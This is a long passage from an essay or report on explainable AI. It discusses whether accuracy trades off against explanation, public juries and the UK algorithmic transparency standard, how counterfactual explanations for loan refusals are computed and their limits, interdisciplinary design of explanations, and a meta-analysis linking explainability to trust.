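Rudin makes the best-known case that the trade-off between accuracy and explanation often doesn't exist. Rudin argues that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones on tables with meaningful columns, such as income and debts, once analysts have prepared the data carefully. For example, on data from Florida, three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend.

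One reason to expect such results is that, when data are limited, many different models usually fit the data almost equally well, and a large set of good models is likely to include one that people can understand. Analysts who understand a model can also find and fix errors in the data, which makes the next version more accurate. The argument is most convincing for tables like the bank's and harder to make for images, where a single pixel means very little and deep learning has a larger advantage. Van der Veer and colleagues accept that simple models can match complex ones on some medical problems, and that jurors would then have had no reason to choose between accuracy and explanation.

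In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell and colleagues (2022) tested the trade-off on two public policy problems. They measured explainability by asking people to perform tasks such as anticipating a model's output or identifying its most important input. They found no direct trade-off between explainability and accuracy, which supports Rudin. But people understood the black-box models about as well as the supposedly interpretable ones, and extra information sometimes confused them. If that is typical, a bank could switch to a simpler model without helping its applicants understand it any better.

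For large language models, recent evidence is mixed. In Chua and Evans's tests, the reasoning model's explanations mentioned the cues that influenced its answers more often than the ordinary model's did, so better reasoning did not lead to worse explanations. But if models continue to write out less of their reasoning, developers may eventually have to choose between the most efficient model and one whose reasoning people can read.

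Some organisations may also exaggerate the problem. At the ICO's meetings with industry, participants generally did not consider technical feasibility an obstacle to explaining AI decisions. Some thought that organisations used technical difficulty as an excuse when they were really concerned about cost. Nussberger and colleagues describe a case in which administrators received Covid-19 vaccines ahead of frontline health workers. The officials responsible blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple formula that someone had written by hand.

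A bank can also keep its neural network and add a post-hoc explanation. This doesn't reduce accuracy, but the explanation may misrepresent how the network reached its output, and none of these surveys asked people whether they would accept that risk. Alternatively, the bank could explain its decision without explaining the network, for instance by saying how much weight the loan officer gave to the score.

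The surveys and juries also treated each system's accuracy as known, whereas a bank has to estimate it. Developers usually set aside some of the data, run the trained model on it, and compare the predictions with what happened. Grote and Buchholz note that this estimate is reliable only under certain conditions, such as having enough data that represent the setting where people will use the model. A network that was right about 95% of past borrowers might do much worse in a recession, or in postcodes where the bank has rarely lent. Explanations can help engineers notice this before the bank loses money, for example by revealing that the network relies on a pattern that no longer holds. Jurors who chose system C could take its 95% accuracy for granted, so they had less reason to want an explanation than they would have had in real life.

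## Should the public help decide what must be explained, and how?

Nearly all the British jurors chose the most accurate system for diagnosing strokes, although it gave no explanation. Their preference would justify a hospital's decision to stop explaining diagnoses only if the public has the authority to decide the matter and the patient has no separate claim to an explanation.

### Who should have the authority?

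Technical experts have the best claim to judge whether a rule can be met and to test whether explanations are faithful. But they can't determine from how a network works how many good borrowers a bank should be allowed to turn away for the sake of clearer refusal letters.

Legislators can make a reluctant company comply, and voters can remove legislators who choose badly. Legislators also have to weigh explanations against what else regulation could achieve for the same cost. *Against “Democratizing AI”* (Himmelreich, 2022) opposes the popular demand that more people should be more involved in more decisions about AI, and would leave control to existing political institutions. This is a serious argument, since regulators answer to a parliament, unlike focus groups, which answer to nobody. But the laws on explanation leave a lot open, and companies and standards committees, which nobody elected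 either, decide much of it.

People suffer the consequences when a system makes a wrong decision about them and nobody explains it. They often have information the model lacks, such as the reason for a gap in their work history. Under a well-known democratic principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, but it is hard to decide who counts as affected. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. For example, a bank's policy on explanations affects the applicant it has just refused, but also future applicants, customers who pay more when other borrowers default, and people who live in a district where nobody can get a mortgage.

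One option is to ask the public at large. Almost anyone may apply for a loan one day, and people who don't yet know whether the bank will accept them have reason to care about both outcomes. The argument is even stronger for public bodies, which act in citizens' name. The UK's Central Digital and Data Office, which led government work on algorithmic transparency, wrote of "a democratic right to explanation" in *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard?* (2021).

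Experts, applicants, legislatures and the public can share these decisions because each is suited to different questions. Experts can judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model, and applicants can say whether it helped them. Only a legislature can make explanations a legal right. The public has most to contribute on questions of value, such as how much accuracy or money to give up for an explanation.

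### What a majority cannot vote away

Some reasons for explaining decisions don't depend on what most people value. In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) separates outcome-based reasons (whether explanations lead to better decisions) from procedural reasons (how an institution ought to treat the people it decides about).

Critics of explainability usually base their case on outcomes. The ethicist A. J. London points out that medicine has often lacked a theory of why its treatments work, and that a less accurate system harms patients by missing diseases or prompting needless tests. On this view, a decision procedure is like a criminal trial as John Rawls described it, which is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough. The philosopher Maya Krishnan adds that a regulator can detect discrimination from statistics on who receives which outcomes, without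 an explanation of the model.

Buijsman replies that, even if accuracy is what matters, an accurate AI doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, because a person usually decides what to do with its output. In one experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive with help from an AI that was right 86% of the time. When it disagreed with them, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases, and they were slightly less accurate with its help (53.9%) than without it (55.5%). Mistakes are also harder to correct when nobody knows the AI's reasoning. An applicant who sees the bank's data can point out a wrong salary, but can't object to how the bank weighed a correct one.

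Buijsman accepts that the outcome-based case for explanations would disappear if an opaque system still led to better final decisions after allowing for all these problems. The public's preferences would then matter a great deal, because somebody has to decide which outcomes are better. Turning away a good borrower and lending to a bad one are both mistakes, and no measurement can establish how many of one are worth accepting to avoid one of the other.

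Other reasons for giving explanations are procedural. Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations for "informed self-advocacy", which means planning around the rules beforehand and holding someone to account afterwards. Others appeal to people's control over their own lives, or to the idea that anyone who exercises power over others has to justify it to them. Buijsman also draws on the view, from work on courts, that a defendant must be allowed to speak even if the judge would reach the right verdict anyway.

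If, for reasons like these, a bank owes applicants an explanation, it still owes them one even if most people prefer accuracy. Similarly, even if most citizens wanted to stop defendants from speaking, because trials would be shorter and the verdicts just as accurate, each defendant would still have the right to speak. Nor can 31 jurors give up an explanation on behalf of a stroke patient, though the patient may choose to go without one.

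Procedural reasons aren't always decisive, though. In the jurors' example, the fully explained system would misdiagnose many more stroke patients, who have a claim to competent treatment. A hospital could reasonably conclude that this claim is stronger than the procedural reasons. It would then be choosing the opaque system to prevent harm to those patients, whatever the result of the vote.

Buijsman thinks institutions can often avoid the choice, because they need to be able to explain the final decision, and they can sometimes do that without explaining the AI. One health insurer used a model to pay straightforward claims automatically. Employees examined all the other claims without help from the model, so every refusal came from a person who could give reasons. A bank could similarly let its network approve the safest applications and send the file of the applicant who earns £30,000 to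 a loan officer who never sees the network's score.

The applicant would get real reasons, but the arrangement has two weaknesses. First, the loan officer knows that every file they review failed to get automatic approval, which may be enough to make them suspicious. Second, if the network quickly approves people from favoured postcodes, everyone else faces closer scrutiny. Each refusal could then come with a truthful explanation, but nobody would have explained the pattern across the city. Buijsman says that approved claims need no contesting. That is true for the person whose claim was paid, but someone from another postcode might want to contest the approval.

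Explanations to individuals can't replace public scrutiny of the whole system. The public can also decide questions about the explanations themselves, such as which decisions are serious enough to require one, what form it should take and how much to spend on it.

### Two juries and 57 professionals

The juries' votes fed into official guidance, so their influence can be traced. The goal itself came from a 2017 independent review on growing the UK's AI industry, not from the juries. The review recommended a framework for explaining AI decisions as one way to support the uptake of AI. The government then gave the job to the Information Commissioner's Office and The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI.

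The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute consulted the 36 jurors and, a month later, held three discussions with 57 data scientists, executives, lawyers and other professionals, according to their *Project explAIn Interim report*. Of the professionals, 43 came from the private sector, nine from the public sector and five from charities and similar bodies. They heard the jurors' conclusions and commented on an outline of the guidance. The jurors' programme had no session for commenting on an outline, and nobody asked the jurors what an explanation should contain, what it should look like or when people should receive it.

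The jurors' reasoning still influenced the interim report. It lists factors that affect how much explanation a decision needs, and several match what jurors had said, such as whether the person can change the things that counted against them and whether the data come from a scientific or a social process. The emphasis on who receives the explanation came mainly from the professionals. Both groups said that context matters, so it's impossible to know how the guidance would have looked without the juries.

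When the jurors discussed how to build confidence in AI decisions, they most often asked for education or public awareness, which the guidance could not provide. These made up 40% of their suggestions and six of the ten they ranked highest. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute promised only to consider how they could help. Some of the professionals had doubts about the idea. One data scientist or researcher warned that greater awareness might lead more people to exercise their rights, which some organisations wouldn't want because of the extra work.

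Neither group had any formal power. The two institutions wrote the guidance, published a draft for consultation in December 2019 and issued the final version in May 2020. When it announced the draft, the ICO cited the jurors' view that AI explanations should resemble human ones in situations where a human would normally give an explanation. The ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* states that the guidance is not a statutory code. It describes good practice, and a company can lawfully depart from it if it meets its legal duties another way. The guidance is now under review because of a 2025 change in data protection law, according to its introductory page, *Explaining decisions made with AI*.

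### When the answer depends on the question

The juries' organisers admit that the jurors' opinions may have changed with the wording of a question, so it may seem unwise to base policy on them.

The RSA, a British charity, ran an earlier jury in 2018. It brought together between 25 and 29 people for four days and asked them under what conditions, "if any", it is appropriate to use automated decision systems. The RSA's *Democratising decisions about technology* reports that the jurors agreed an organisation has a greater duty to explain when the outcome could be bad for the person. They suggested a legal requirement for explanation and a right to appeal. DeepMind, an AI company with an interest in the answer, paid for the jury, although an advisory board was meant to protect the jury's independence. The jury's proposals were not binding and went into a toolkit for other organisations.

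Framing is a good reason to distrust the exact number of votes for each system, but a weaker reason to ignore the arguments people gave. The ICO jurors' reasons for wanting explanations in recruitment would still hold if the accurate system had been right 90% of the time instead of 95%. Organisers can measure the effect of framing by giving different juries different versions of a question. The ICO couldn't do this because its two juries used the same design. A third jury, asked to imagine being misdiagnosed, would have helped measure it.

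Framing also influences experts. DARPA's managers, for example, assumed from the start that there was a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. An engineer who has spent years treating explanation as a way to debug models may find it as hard as a juror would to see the question differently.

### How the public changed a government template

The public had a clearer influence on the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template in which public bodies publish how and why they use an algorithm. Officials first asked outside experts what information they wanted to see, sorted the answers into categories, and checked which of the information public bodies already collected. Then they turned to the public, the standard's intended audience. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which advised the government on data, explains in *Engaging with the public about algorithmic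 transparency in the public sector* (2021) that it didn't simply run a survey because participants needed time to learn first. Its polling had found that 38% of people were unaware that algorithms supported decisions using personal data.

For *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021), the research company BritainThinks recruited 36 people, of whom 32 finished. A third had recent experience of one of the situations they would discuss: automated parking enforcement, video job interviews, and the police or courts. Participants ranked the categories of information in discussion groups and online, then designed sample notices.

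Members of the public consulted on the UK's algorithmic transparency standard most wanted to know what the algorithm does, why the public body uses it, and how to ask a question. They recommended putting these basics in a first tier and details such as data sets, risks and human oversight in a second tier for anyone who wanted more. Officials adopted the two tiers. In Open Government Partnership's *Strengthening Algorithmic Transparency in the United Kingdom*, officials describe the standard as based directly on their work with colleagues, experts and the public.

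But the government left out an important part of what participants wanted, which was for public bodies to tell the people affected by high-risk uses up front, for instance with a letter or a sign. In the first version of the standard, public bodies published both tiers on the government's website. A jobseeker whose video interview an algorithm had scored would therefore have to know the record existed and go looking for it. BritainThinks had warned that few people would look, and that publishing information without drawing attention to it would probably do little for public knowledge or trust.

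The participants helped to design a useful template, but it also had little effect until the government ordered departments to use it. The government published the template in November 2021 and made it mandatory across central government in 2024. By May 2025 there were 59 records, 53 of them from the previous 12 months, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). Only six had therefore appeared in the first two and a half years. The total had reached 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*.

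### Is deliberation too slow?

AI changes faster than democracies do. An essay on democratising AI from Publix, a Berlin centre for journalism, describes a common worry that democratic publics move slowly, change course capriciously and may ignore scientific and technical expertise. The guidance on explaining AI decisions was slow to appear, with the final version published 31 months after the review recommended it in October 2017.

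Deliberation took up very little of that time, so leaving out the public would have saved only a few weeks. Each jury sat for five days, and BritainThinks finished its fieldwork for the transparency standard in four weeks. The delays came before and after, while institutions commissioned the work, drafted documents, consulted on them and, for the standard, waited more than two years before requiring anyone to comply.

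The objection is stronger when the public is asked about methods. If a jury had recommended a particular kind of feature attribution in 2019, its advice would have dated quickly, and no jury can meet every time a company releases a model. But some questions stay relevant much longer than the technology. American lenders' duty to give reasons for refusing credit, for example, applies whether they use scorecards or neural networks. A jury can reasonably be asked whether applicants should learn the real reason for a refusal, because the answer doesn't depend on which model the bank uses.

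### Participation for show

A jury in Brussels had much less effect than either British exercise, and its organisers have been frank about why. Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026), in *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, describe asking residents how an AI system should share out electricity during a brownout, when there isn't enough for everyone. About 100 people volunteered, and an algorithm picked 20 to reflect the local population. Fourteen came to the first eight-hour session, 12 to the second and nine to the last.

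When jurors asked how the system would work, the researchers often couldn't say, because it didn't exist and had no data set, model or plan for its use. The jurors wrote stories about the future, ranked values and chose between imaginary households. They produced seven principles, several of which concern explanation. For example, the system should give access to its algorithms so that it is "auditable, in common language", and should take users' objections into account. Making the algorithms auditable in common language would probably take two documents, one for auditors and one for residents. Pop Stefanija and Heyman find it ironic that the list resembles the abstract principles that experts produce without consulting the public.

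The organisers had also told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should share out electricity at all, because the project was about AI. One juror complained afterwards that there had been "no debate about if AI is necessary". Participants in the Austrian employment study had raised the same question without prompting. A jury that is not allowed to ask it can only choose the conditions under which a system is introduced.

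Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call the general danger "participation-washing". They note that machine learning already depends on much participation that people never agreed to, such as labelling pictures to prove to a website that they are human. They call this participation as work, and argue that companies should ask for consent and offer payment. Participation as consultation means short projects such as workshops, which can be just for show when a city requires them for a permit and the experts then ignore what people say. Participation as justice means a lasting partnership in which both sides share the benefits. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) adds that in such partnerships communities help to decide whether anyone should build a model at all. It compares this with Sherry Arnstein's "ladder" of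 citizen participation, which concerns how much power citizens gain.

By this standard, the British and Brussels exercises were all consultations. There is also some historical reason for suspicion. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes how large American companies took up participatory design in the 1970s and 1980s to make better office products at lower cost. Customers benefited somewhat, but the participants were very unlikely to gain any power.

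Institutions should still ask the public, because otherwise the people who already make the decisions would go on making them with even less accountability. But they should make empty participation easy to detect. Organisers can let participants reject the whole proposal, as the RSA's wording "if any" allowed. They can also promise in advance to publish what they did with each recommendation and why. Because BritainThinks published its findings, anyone can compare them with the standard and see that the letters and signs are missing. Sloane and colleagues would want more, including relationships that continue after the workshop. They accept that this is expensive and conflicts with the industry's wish to sell one product everywhere without adding to its costs.

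Timing is harder to fix. The Brussels researchers asked early, when nothing had been decided but there was also nothing concrete to discuss. If a bank waits until its network is running, applicants can discuss real refusals, but the bank has already paid for the network. It would probably make sense to ask twice, first about whether and why to use a system, and again after a trial, when people can read actual explanations.

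### Few, unelected and in need of an advocate

Groups of 36 jurors, 32 online participants and nine people in Brussels are too small to represent a country. The participants also wanted to take part, and some of those in Brussels said they came because they were already interested in AI or civic life. Choosing carefully among volunteers can't correct for the absence of people who never volunteered.

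This is a decisive objection to giving such groups the final say, but it matters less if they advise people who have authority. A small group that has studied a problem can produce an argument that officials hadn't considered, and one good argument can be enough to justify a change. A government still needs a survey to find out how many citizens agree, and a legislature to impose a duty. Without these groups, unelected people may still write the details, as they did for the NIST principles.

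Most participants in the transparency study didn't expect to read much about algorithms unless something went wrong for them. They still wanted all the information to be public, so that journalists and researchers could examine it on their behalf.

Judith Faßbender proposes a formal version of this role in *Why explainable AI needs such a thing as Society* (2022), published by HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research. Faßbender would add a "public advocate" to the usual audiences for explanations. This is a person or organisation, such as the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, that looks after the interests of the general public or of a particular group. An advocate would need to know how the system works in general and what goes into it, and would also need explanations of individual cases and evidence of how they affect people.

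The main argument for an advocate is that some harms are visible only in aggregate. A single search suggestion or recommended video matters too little for anyone to contest, but billions of them can help an extremist movement grow. The refused loan matters a great deal to the applicant, but a pattern of refusals is likewise visible only in aggregate, and an advocate could pursue it after individual applicants had lost interest. Advocates also have more expertise and bargaining power than one applicant. If developers consult them early enough, they can object before the system is in use.

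The proposal does not specify who would choose the advocate or how disagreements between advocates would be resolved. One example is the German medical chamber, which could teach radiologists about the limits of image recognition. That would be valuable, but the chamber represents doctors. On a question such as how much to tell patients about a mistaken diagnosis, patients might want someone else to speak for them. Campaign groups have their own donors and causes. A citizens' jury could help by setting an advocate's priorities. Jurors have no organisation to protect, and the advocate can keep working after the jury has finished.

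An advocate would also need a right to information. Banks have little reason to give refusal rates by postcode to a group that may use them in a campaign, and European and American laws entitle refused applicants to explanations of only their own cases. Unless legislators require banks to disclose more, the advocate would have to collect refusal letters from applicants and try to work out the pattern from them.

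## What do interdisciplinary teams add?

A legislature can require banks to tell applicants the real reasons for a refusal, but someone still has to extract those reasons from a neural network and explain them in a letter that applicants can use. Few people know enough to do this alone. An engineer may be able to identify which inputs mattered but not know what the law requires or how an applicant will read the letter. The influence of other disciplines is easiest to see in the counterfactual explanation, which a lawyer, an ethicist and a machine-learning researcher proposed together in 2017.

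### How people explain things to each other

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) says that most AI researchers relied on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation. Miller, a computer scientist who had also accused researchers of designing explanations for themselves, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to learn how people explain things in everyday life.

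One finding is that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even if they mention only the first. An applicant who asks "why did you refuse me?" may mean "why didn't you approve me?", and low income could be a good answer. But if the applicant means "why me and not my colleague, who earns the same?", income can't be the answer, and the bank has to mention something that differs between them, such as their postcodes. Miller illustrates this with imaginary software that identifies arthropods. When a user asks why it labelled a picture a spider and not a beetle, it only has to say that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. If the user objects that an octopus also has eight, the number of legs no longer answers the question, and the software has to explain that it can only classify arthropods.

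People also expect an explanation to give one or two causes, although the complete list might be endless. They find statistics unsatisfying without an underlying cause, so a loan applicant may not feel they understand a refusal much better after learning that people with similar finances often default. They treat explanation as a conversation in which the explainer considers what the other person already knows and answers follow-up questions, which a chatbot could do but a refusal letter can't.

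These findings describe what people expect from each other, and meeting the same expectations may not help them check a machine's decision. A letter that gives two causes may seem complete but leave out the one the applicant would have contested. Miller acknowledges that cognitive biases influence which causes people select. One computer scientist wrote the review by reading widely, so engineers can evidently learn a lot from other disciplines without forming a team.

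### A legal problem and an existing calculation

Wachter and colleagues started from a legal problem. They believed the GDPR gave people no binding right to an explanation, and companies had trade secrets to protect. So they asked what a person could do with an explanation, rather than how to describe a network's workings, and settled on three aims: understanding a decision, contesting it and getting a better result next time. They wanted companies to provide counterfactuals for favourable decisions as well as refusals, and for decisions made partly by humans.

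The idea of what an explanation should provide came from philosophy. Some philosophers think a person who knows something would not believe it if it were false. Wachter and colleagues adapted this condition to machines, proposing that a fact helps explain a system's conclusion if the system would not have reached that conclusion had the fact been different. They also borrowed the idea of the "closest possible world", which differs as little as possible from the real one.

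Machine learning researchers who study how to fool image classifiers already had a way to search for the smallest change to a picture that makes the software label it differently. Wachter and colleagues point out that this is a counterfactual by another name. The same kind of search, which had been useful mainly for attacking models, could also be used to tell an applicant what would have changed a decision.

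### Finding the nearest approved applicant

When engineers train a network, they hold the examples fixed and adjust the weights. To find a counterfactual, they hold the weights fixed and adjust the applicant. Wachter and colleagues look for altered data x′ that make this total as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered data, and y′ is the score needed for approval. The first term penalises missing that score, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The second term, d, is the distance between the real and altered data. The computer solves the problem repeatedly, increasing λ each time, until the score is close enough to the target.

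To measure distance, they divide the change in each input by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how much that input typically varies, and add up the results. Suppose five past applicants earned £20,000, £28,000, £35,000, £45,000 and £90,000. The median is £35,000, and the gaps from it are £15,000, £7,000, zero, £10,000 and £55,000. The median absolute deviation is the median of those gaps, £10,000. It would still be £10,000 if the richest applicant had earned £1 million.

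In a made-up example, a model scores loan applicants by subtracting 1.5 times their debts from their income, both in thousands of pounds, and approves anyone whose score reaches 30. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and debts of £10,000 scores 30 − 15 = 15. The table compares three ways of reaching 30 at two banks that use this model. The median deviation of income is £10,000 at both banks, but the median deviation of debts is £4,000 at the first and £8,000 at the second.

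| Change | Distance at the first bank | Distance at the second bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income rises by £15,000 | 15/10 = 1.5 | 15/10 = 1.5 |
| Debts fall by £10,000 | 10/4 = 2.5 | 10/8 = 1.25 |
| Income rises by £7,500 and debts fall by £5,000 | 0.75 + 1.25 = 2 | 0.75 + 0.625 = 1.375 |

The first bank would tell the applicant that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. The search gets closer to this figure as λ increases. With λ at 0.01, it stops at £40,000 because the penalty for the remaining gap is smaller than the penalty for changing the income further. With λ at 1, it reaches £44,950.

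Adding up the changes in this way usually gives a solution that alters only a few inputs. If the first bank squared each scaled change before adding, the nearest solution would be to earn about £11,000 more and owe about £2,600 less. Wachter and colleagues preferred solutions that change few inputs because they are easier to communicate.

The researchers tried the method on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. With plain squared distances, the search first gave unrealistic results, such as a race of 0.3 or −1 on a scale where 0 meant white and 1 meant black. When the researchers allowed only 0 or 1 for race, it raised one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4. They fixed this by scaling the inputs and adding up absolute changes instead of squared ones. One black student would then have had to score higher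 on the exam and be white to get an average prediction.

That counterfactual showed that the network depended on race, but the counterfactuals for the three white students in the example changed only the exam score. Wachter and colleagues warn that when a counterfactual leaves an attribute unchanged, this is not evidence that the attribute was irrelevant.

### Near for the model, far for the applicant

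The two banks in the table use the same model but give the same applicant different advice, only because their other customers differ. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes this problem with two lenders. One equates a year in the same job with $5,000 of income, and the other equates it with $10,000. Neither figure reflects how hard it would be for a particular applicant to earn more or to wait a year.

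The action someone takes to change one input may also change others. Suppose the applicant follows the first bank's advice by moving to a job that pays £45,000. If the bank's real model also rewards long employment, the applicant loses credit for ten years with the same employer, and the bank may refuse again. The letter didn't mention length of employment, so the applicant had no reason to protect it. Someone who stays and gets a raise might qualify with less than £45,000, because they have also been in the job longer.

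Barocas and colleagues list other ways for accurate advice to fail. A model might favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so someone who improves gradually could overshoot the favoured range. The counterfactual might show how to qualify for an expensive loan when the applicant only wants a cheap one. The bank might also retrain its model before the applicant returns. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues therefore thought the law should treat the counterfactual as a promise the bank must keep.

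A bank could give better advice if it knew about the applicant's health, family and plans, but few people would want their lender to have that information. Clients tell lawyers equally private things, but lawyers, unlike lenders, have a duty to act in their clients' interest. The bank might choose the counterfactual that leads to the most profitable loan. Wachter and colleagues suggested offering several counterfactuals so that people could choose, but Barocas and colleagues reply that enough of them would reveal the model, and companies liked counterfactuals partly because they protected it.

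The original proposal has a reasonable defence against part of this criticism. Wachter and colleagues knew that their method ignored how inputs affect one another. They argued that accurate causal models are very hard to build, and that people could use counterfactuals to look for errors in their data. If a clerk typed £30,000 instead of £45,000, correcting the mistake would not affect the applicant's length of employment, so holding the other inputs fixed makes sense. Holding them fixed is much less safe when the applicant wants to know what to do next.

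The bigger problem is that one formula has to serve three purposes. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) uses age to show how these purposes conflict. Nobody can become younger, so advice on getting a loan should leave age out. But an applicant who wants to contest a refusal may need to know that the bank would have approved someone younger, and a search restricted to things people can change would miss this. The lawyer's list of purposes was sound, but the team needed more than one search to serve them.

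### A hundred methods and few tests

Wachter and colleagues also assumed that people would find counterfactuals easy to understand. They cited a 1956 psychology paper suggesting that working memory holds about seven items, but did not test their explanations on anyone. Other researchers then developed many new versions of the method, mostly without testing them on people either.

Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, reviewed 117 papers covering 100 distinct methods. Thirty-six of the papers reported a study with users, and 25 of those tested the method they proposed. Only seven compared it with another method. Nearly all of the 100 methods therefore lack evidence that they help users more than an alternative would.

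Existing studies mostly favour counterfactuals over no explanation, although some found that counterfactuals take more mental effort or do no better than other kinds of explanation. Many studies used examples that no algorithm had produced, so they may have missed errors that real algorithms can make but a researcher writing an example would avoid. Keane and colleagues mention the possibility of an algorithm producing a house with 2.312 rooms, which might be mathematically close to a real house with two.

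The designers also disagreed about how many inputs a counterfactual should change, with proposals ranging from one or two to as many as 30. When a group at the University of Ulm tested this, participants rated explanations with two or three changes well above those with one. So explanations that change as few inputs as possible may change too few, even though they seemed the obvious choice for users. But a single change might still be best for someone contesting a refusal, if it shows that their postcode affected the decision.

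### From a need to a test

Freiesleben and König think researchers should choose an explanation's purpose first, because the purpose determines what counts as success. If an explanation is for debugging, researchers should test whether developers catch more bugs with it. In the table, the example is an applicant who wants to know whether there are grounds to contest the refusal. The division of labour is a suggestion, based partly on Freiesleben and König's list of conceptual, technical, psychological and ethical questions.

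| Step | What the team produces | Who is best placed to do it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Need | A description of what refused applicants want to challenge, and what stops them | Applicants, and social scientists who interview them |
| Requirement | "Disclose any input that would have reversed the decision by itself, even if the applicant can't change it" | Lawyers and ethicists |
| Method | A search that varies one input at a time, including age and postcode | Machine-learning engineers |
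| Presentation | A short letter with the result and instructions for objecting | Designers and psychologists |
| First test | A check that changing the postcode really does reverse the network's decision | Engineers |
| Second test | An experiment on whether people spot wrongful refusals more often with this letter than with the usual one | Psychologists |

After a failed test, the team returns to an earlier step. If the network reverses its decision but readers of the letter miss the problem, the presentation needs work. If readers understand the letter but it doesn't help them object, the team may have misunderstood what they need. Freiesleben and König add that researchers should abandon even an explanation that achieves its purpose if that purpose is morally questionable, a problem that no experiment on users would show.

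The ethicist still has work to do after the requirement is set. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) points out that explanation methods describe what a model did but don't justify it. An engineer can show that the network gave postcodes a large weight because this improved its predictions during training. That doesn't settle whether the bank should have let the network use postcodes. People made that decision, and one of them has to answer for it.

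*Beyond Technocratic XAI*, by a team from computer science, social data science and philosophy, divides the design of an explanation into three questions: who needs it, what it should cover, and how to deliver it. "Who" covers people's goals and their knowledge of the subject and the technology. "What" includes whether to explain one decision or the whole model, how much access the designers have to the model's internals, and how much computing power is available. "How" is a choice among numbers, pictures, text and interactive tools. For someone in the applicant's position, the framework suggests counterfactuals in ordinary language.

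Its worked example is an imaginary hospital model that predicts whether a heart-failure patient will return within 30 days. The designers choose a clinician as the audience and feature attribution as the method, because the hospital has little money and the clinician needs reasons for a single prediction. They deliver a one-sentence summary and a bar chart of the main factors: a recent emergency admission (+0.24), low sodium (+0.18) and high blood pressure (+0.15). This design leaves out the patient, a limitation acknowledged in the accompanying discussion.

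The example also contains a mistake. The summary sentence attributes the risk to the emergency visit, low sodium and "multiple prior readmissions", but the chart's top three factors include blood pressure, not prior readmissions. A busy clinician who read only the sentence could come away with the wrong third reason. Each design choice is sensible, and the error appears when somebody translates the numbers into words, which is typically where one specialist hands work to another. Comparing the sentence with the chart would have caught it. The framework does recommend evaluation, but testing isn't one of the three questions, and its authors leave trials with real users to future work.

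### Do mixed teams produce better explanations?

Researchers are often urged to work across disciplines. Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, list this among 27 open problems (28 in the version published in 2024). They blame the difficulty partly on the number of papers, since researchers who can't keep up with their own field have no time to follow others. Disciplines also use the same words differently. Some researchers treat "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms, while others distinguish sharply between them. Proposed remedies include a shared library of research, a common glossary, and grants reserved for joint projects.

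The mix of disciplines in a team can be uneven. The 2023 version has 19 authors, including two from philosophy departments and one from a centre for law and technology, while most of the others work in computing, mathematics or engineering. It suggests adding AI-driven virtual participants to improve studies with people. A psychologist would first want to know whether the virtual participants misread explanations in the same ways as real applicants, which would require testing real applicants too.

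Freiesleben and König, a philosopher of science and a statistician, write that a single field "would fail terribly" at explainable AI. They base this claim on the kinds of question involved. Neither they nor Longo and colleagues compare the explanations that interdisciplinary and single-field teams produce. Both papers' arguments are plausible, but without that comparison they can't show how much better an explanation gets when a lawyer or psychologist joins the team.

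The history of counterfactual explanations is at best weak evidence of what interdisciplinary teams add. Wachter and colleagues, a mixed team, made the idea popular, and the EU's highest court later suggested something very similar. But they credit Martens and Provost with a related method from 2013, which explained why software had classified a web page as "adult" by finding words whose removal would change the result. That method didn't extend easily to quantities like income, but it shows that the basic idea could be developed without a lawyer. DARPA's psychologists were more useful for designing experiments than for building a model of explanation.

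An experiment could give a more direct answer. Researchers could ask a dozen or more teams to explain the same lending model, assign a lawyer and a psychologist to half of them at random, and measure how often applicants who receive each team's letters spot a wrongful refusal. The experiment would ideally also include teams of engineers whose only preparation is reading Miller's review and the relevant law. If they did as well as the mixed teams, companies could get most of the benefit by having their engineers do a few days' reading.

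## Do explanations make people trust AI more?

On average, people who find an AI system more explainable trust it more, but the link is weak. It shows up more clearly in questionnaires than in what people do.

### A small average from very different studies

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, combined 90 studies in a meta-analysis, which averages the studies' results and gives more weight to the more precise ones. They found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and users' trust, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

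About 4% of the variation in trust goes along with explainability, a share found by squaring the correlation. The rest goes along with other things, which might include how accurate the system is or how readily a person trusts technology. If ratings of explainability and trust both follow a bell curve, then of two randomly chosen users, the one who finds the system more explainable will also trust it more than the other does about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the ratings were unrelated.

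The 95% interval for the average is narrow, from 0.174 to 0.218, but results differ widely between studies. Atf and Lewis report an I-squared of 78%, which means that 78% of the variation in results comes from real differences between the studies and the rest from luck in who took part. A rough calculation suggests that the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.4, depending on the setting. This calculation treats the studies as equally large and assumes that the 95% interval comes from the random-effects model, which allows for real differences between studies and which Atf and Lewis recommend. The bank therefore can't assume that its own explanations will have the average effect.

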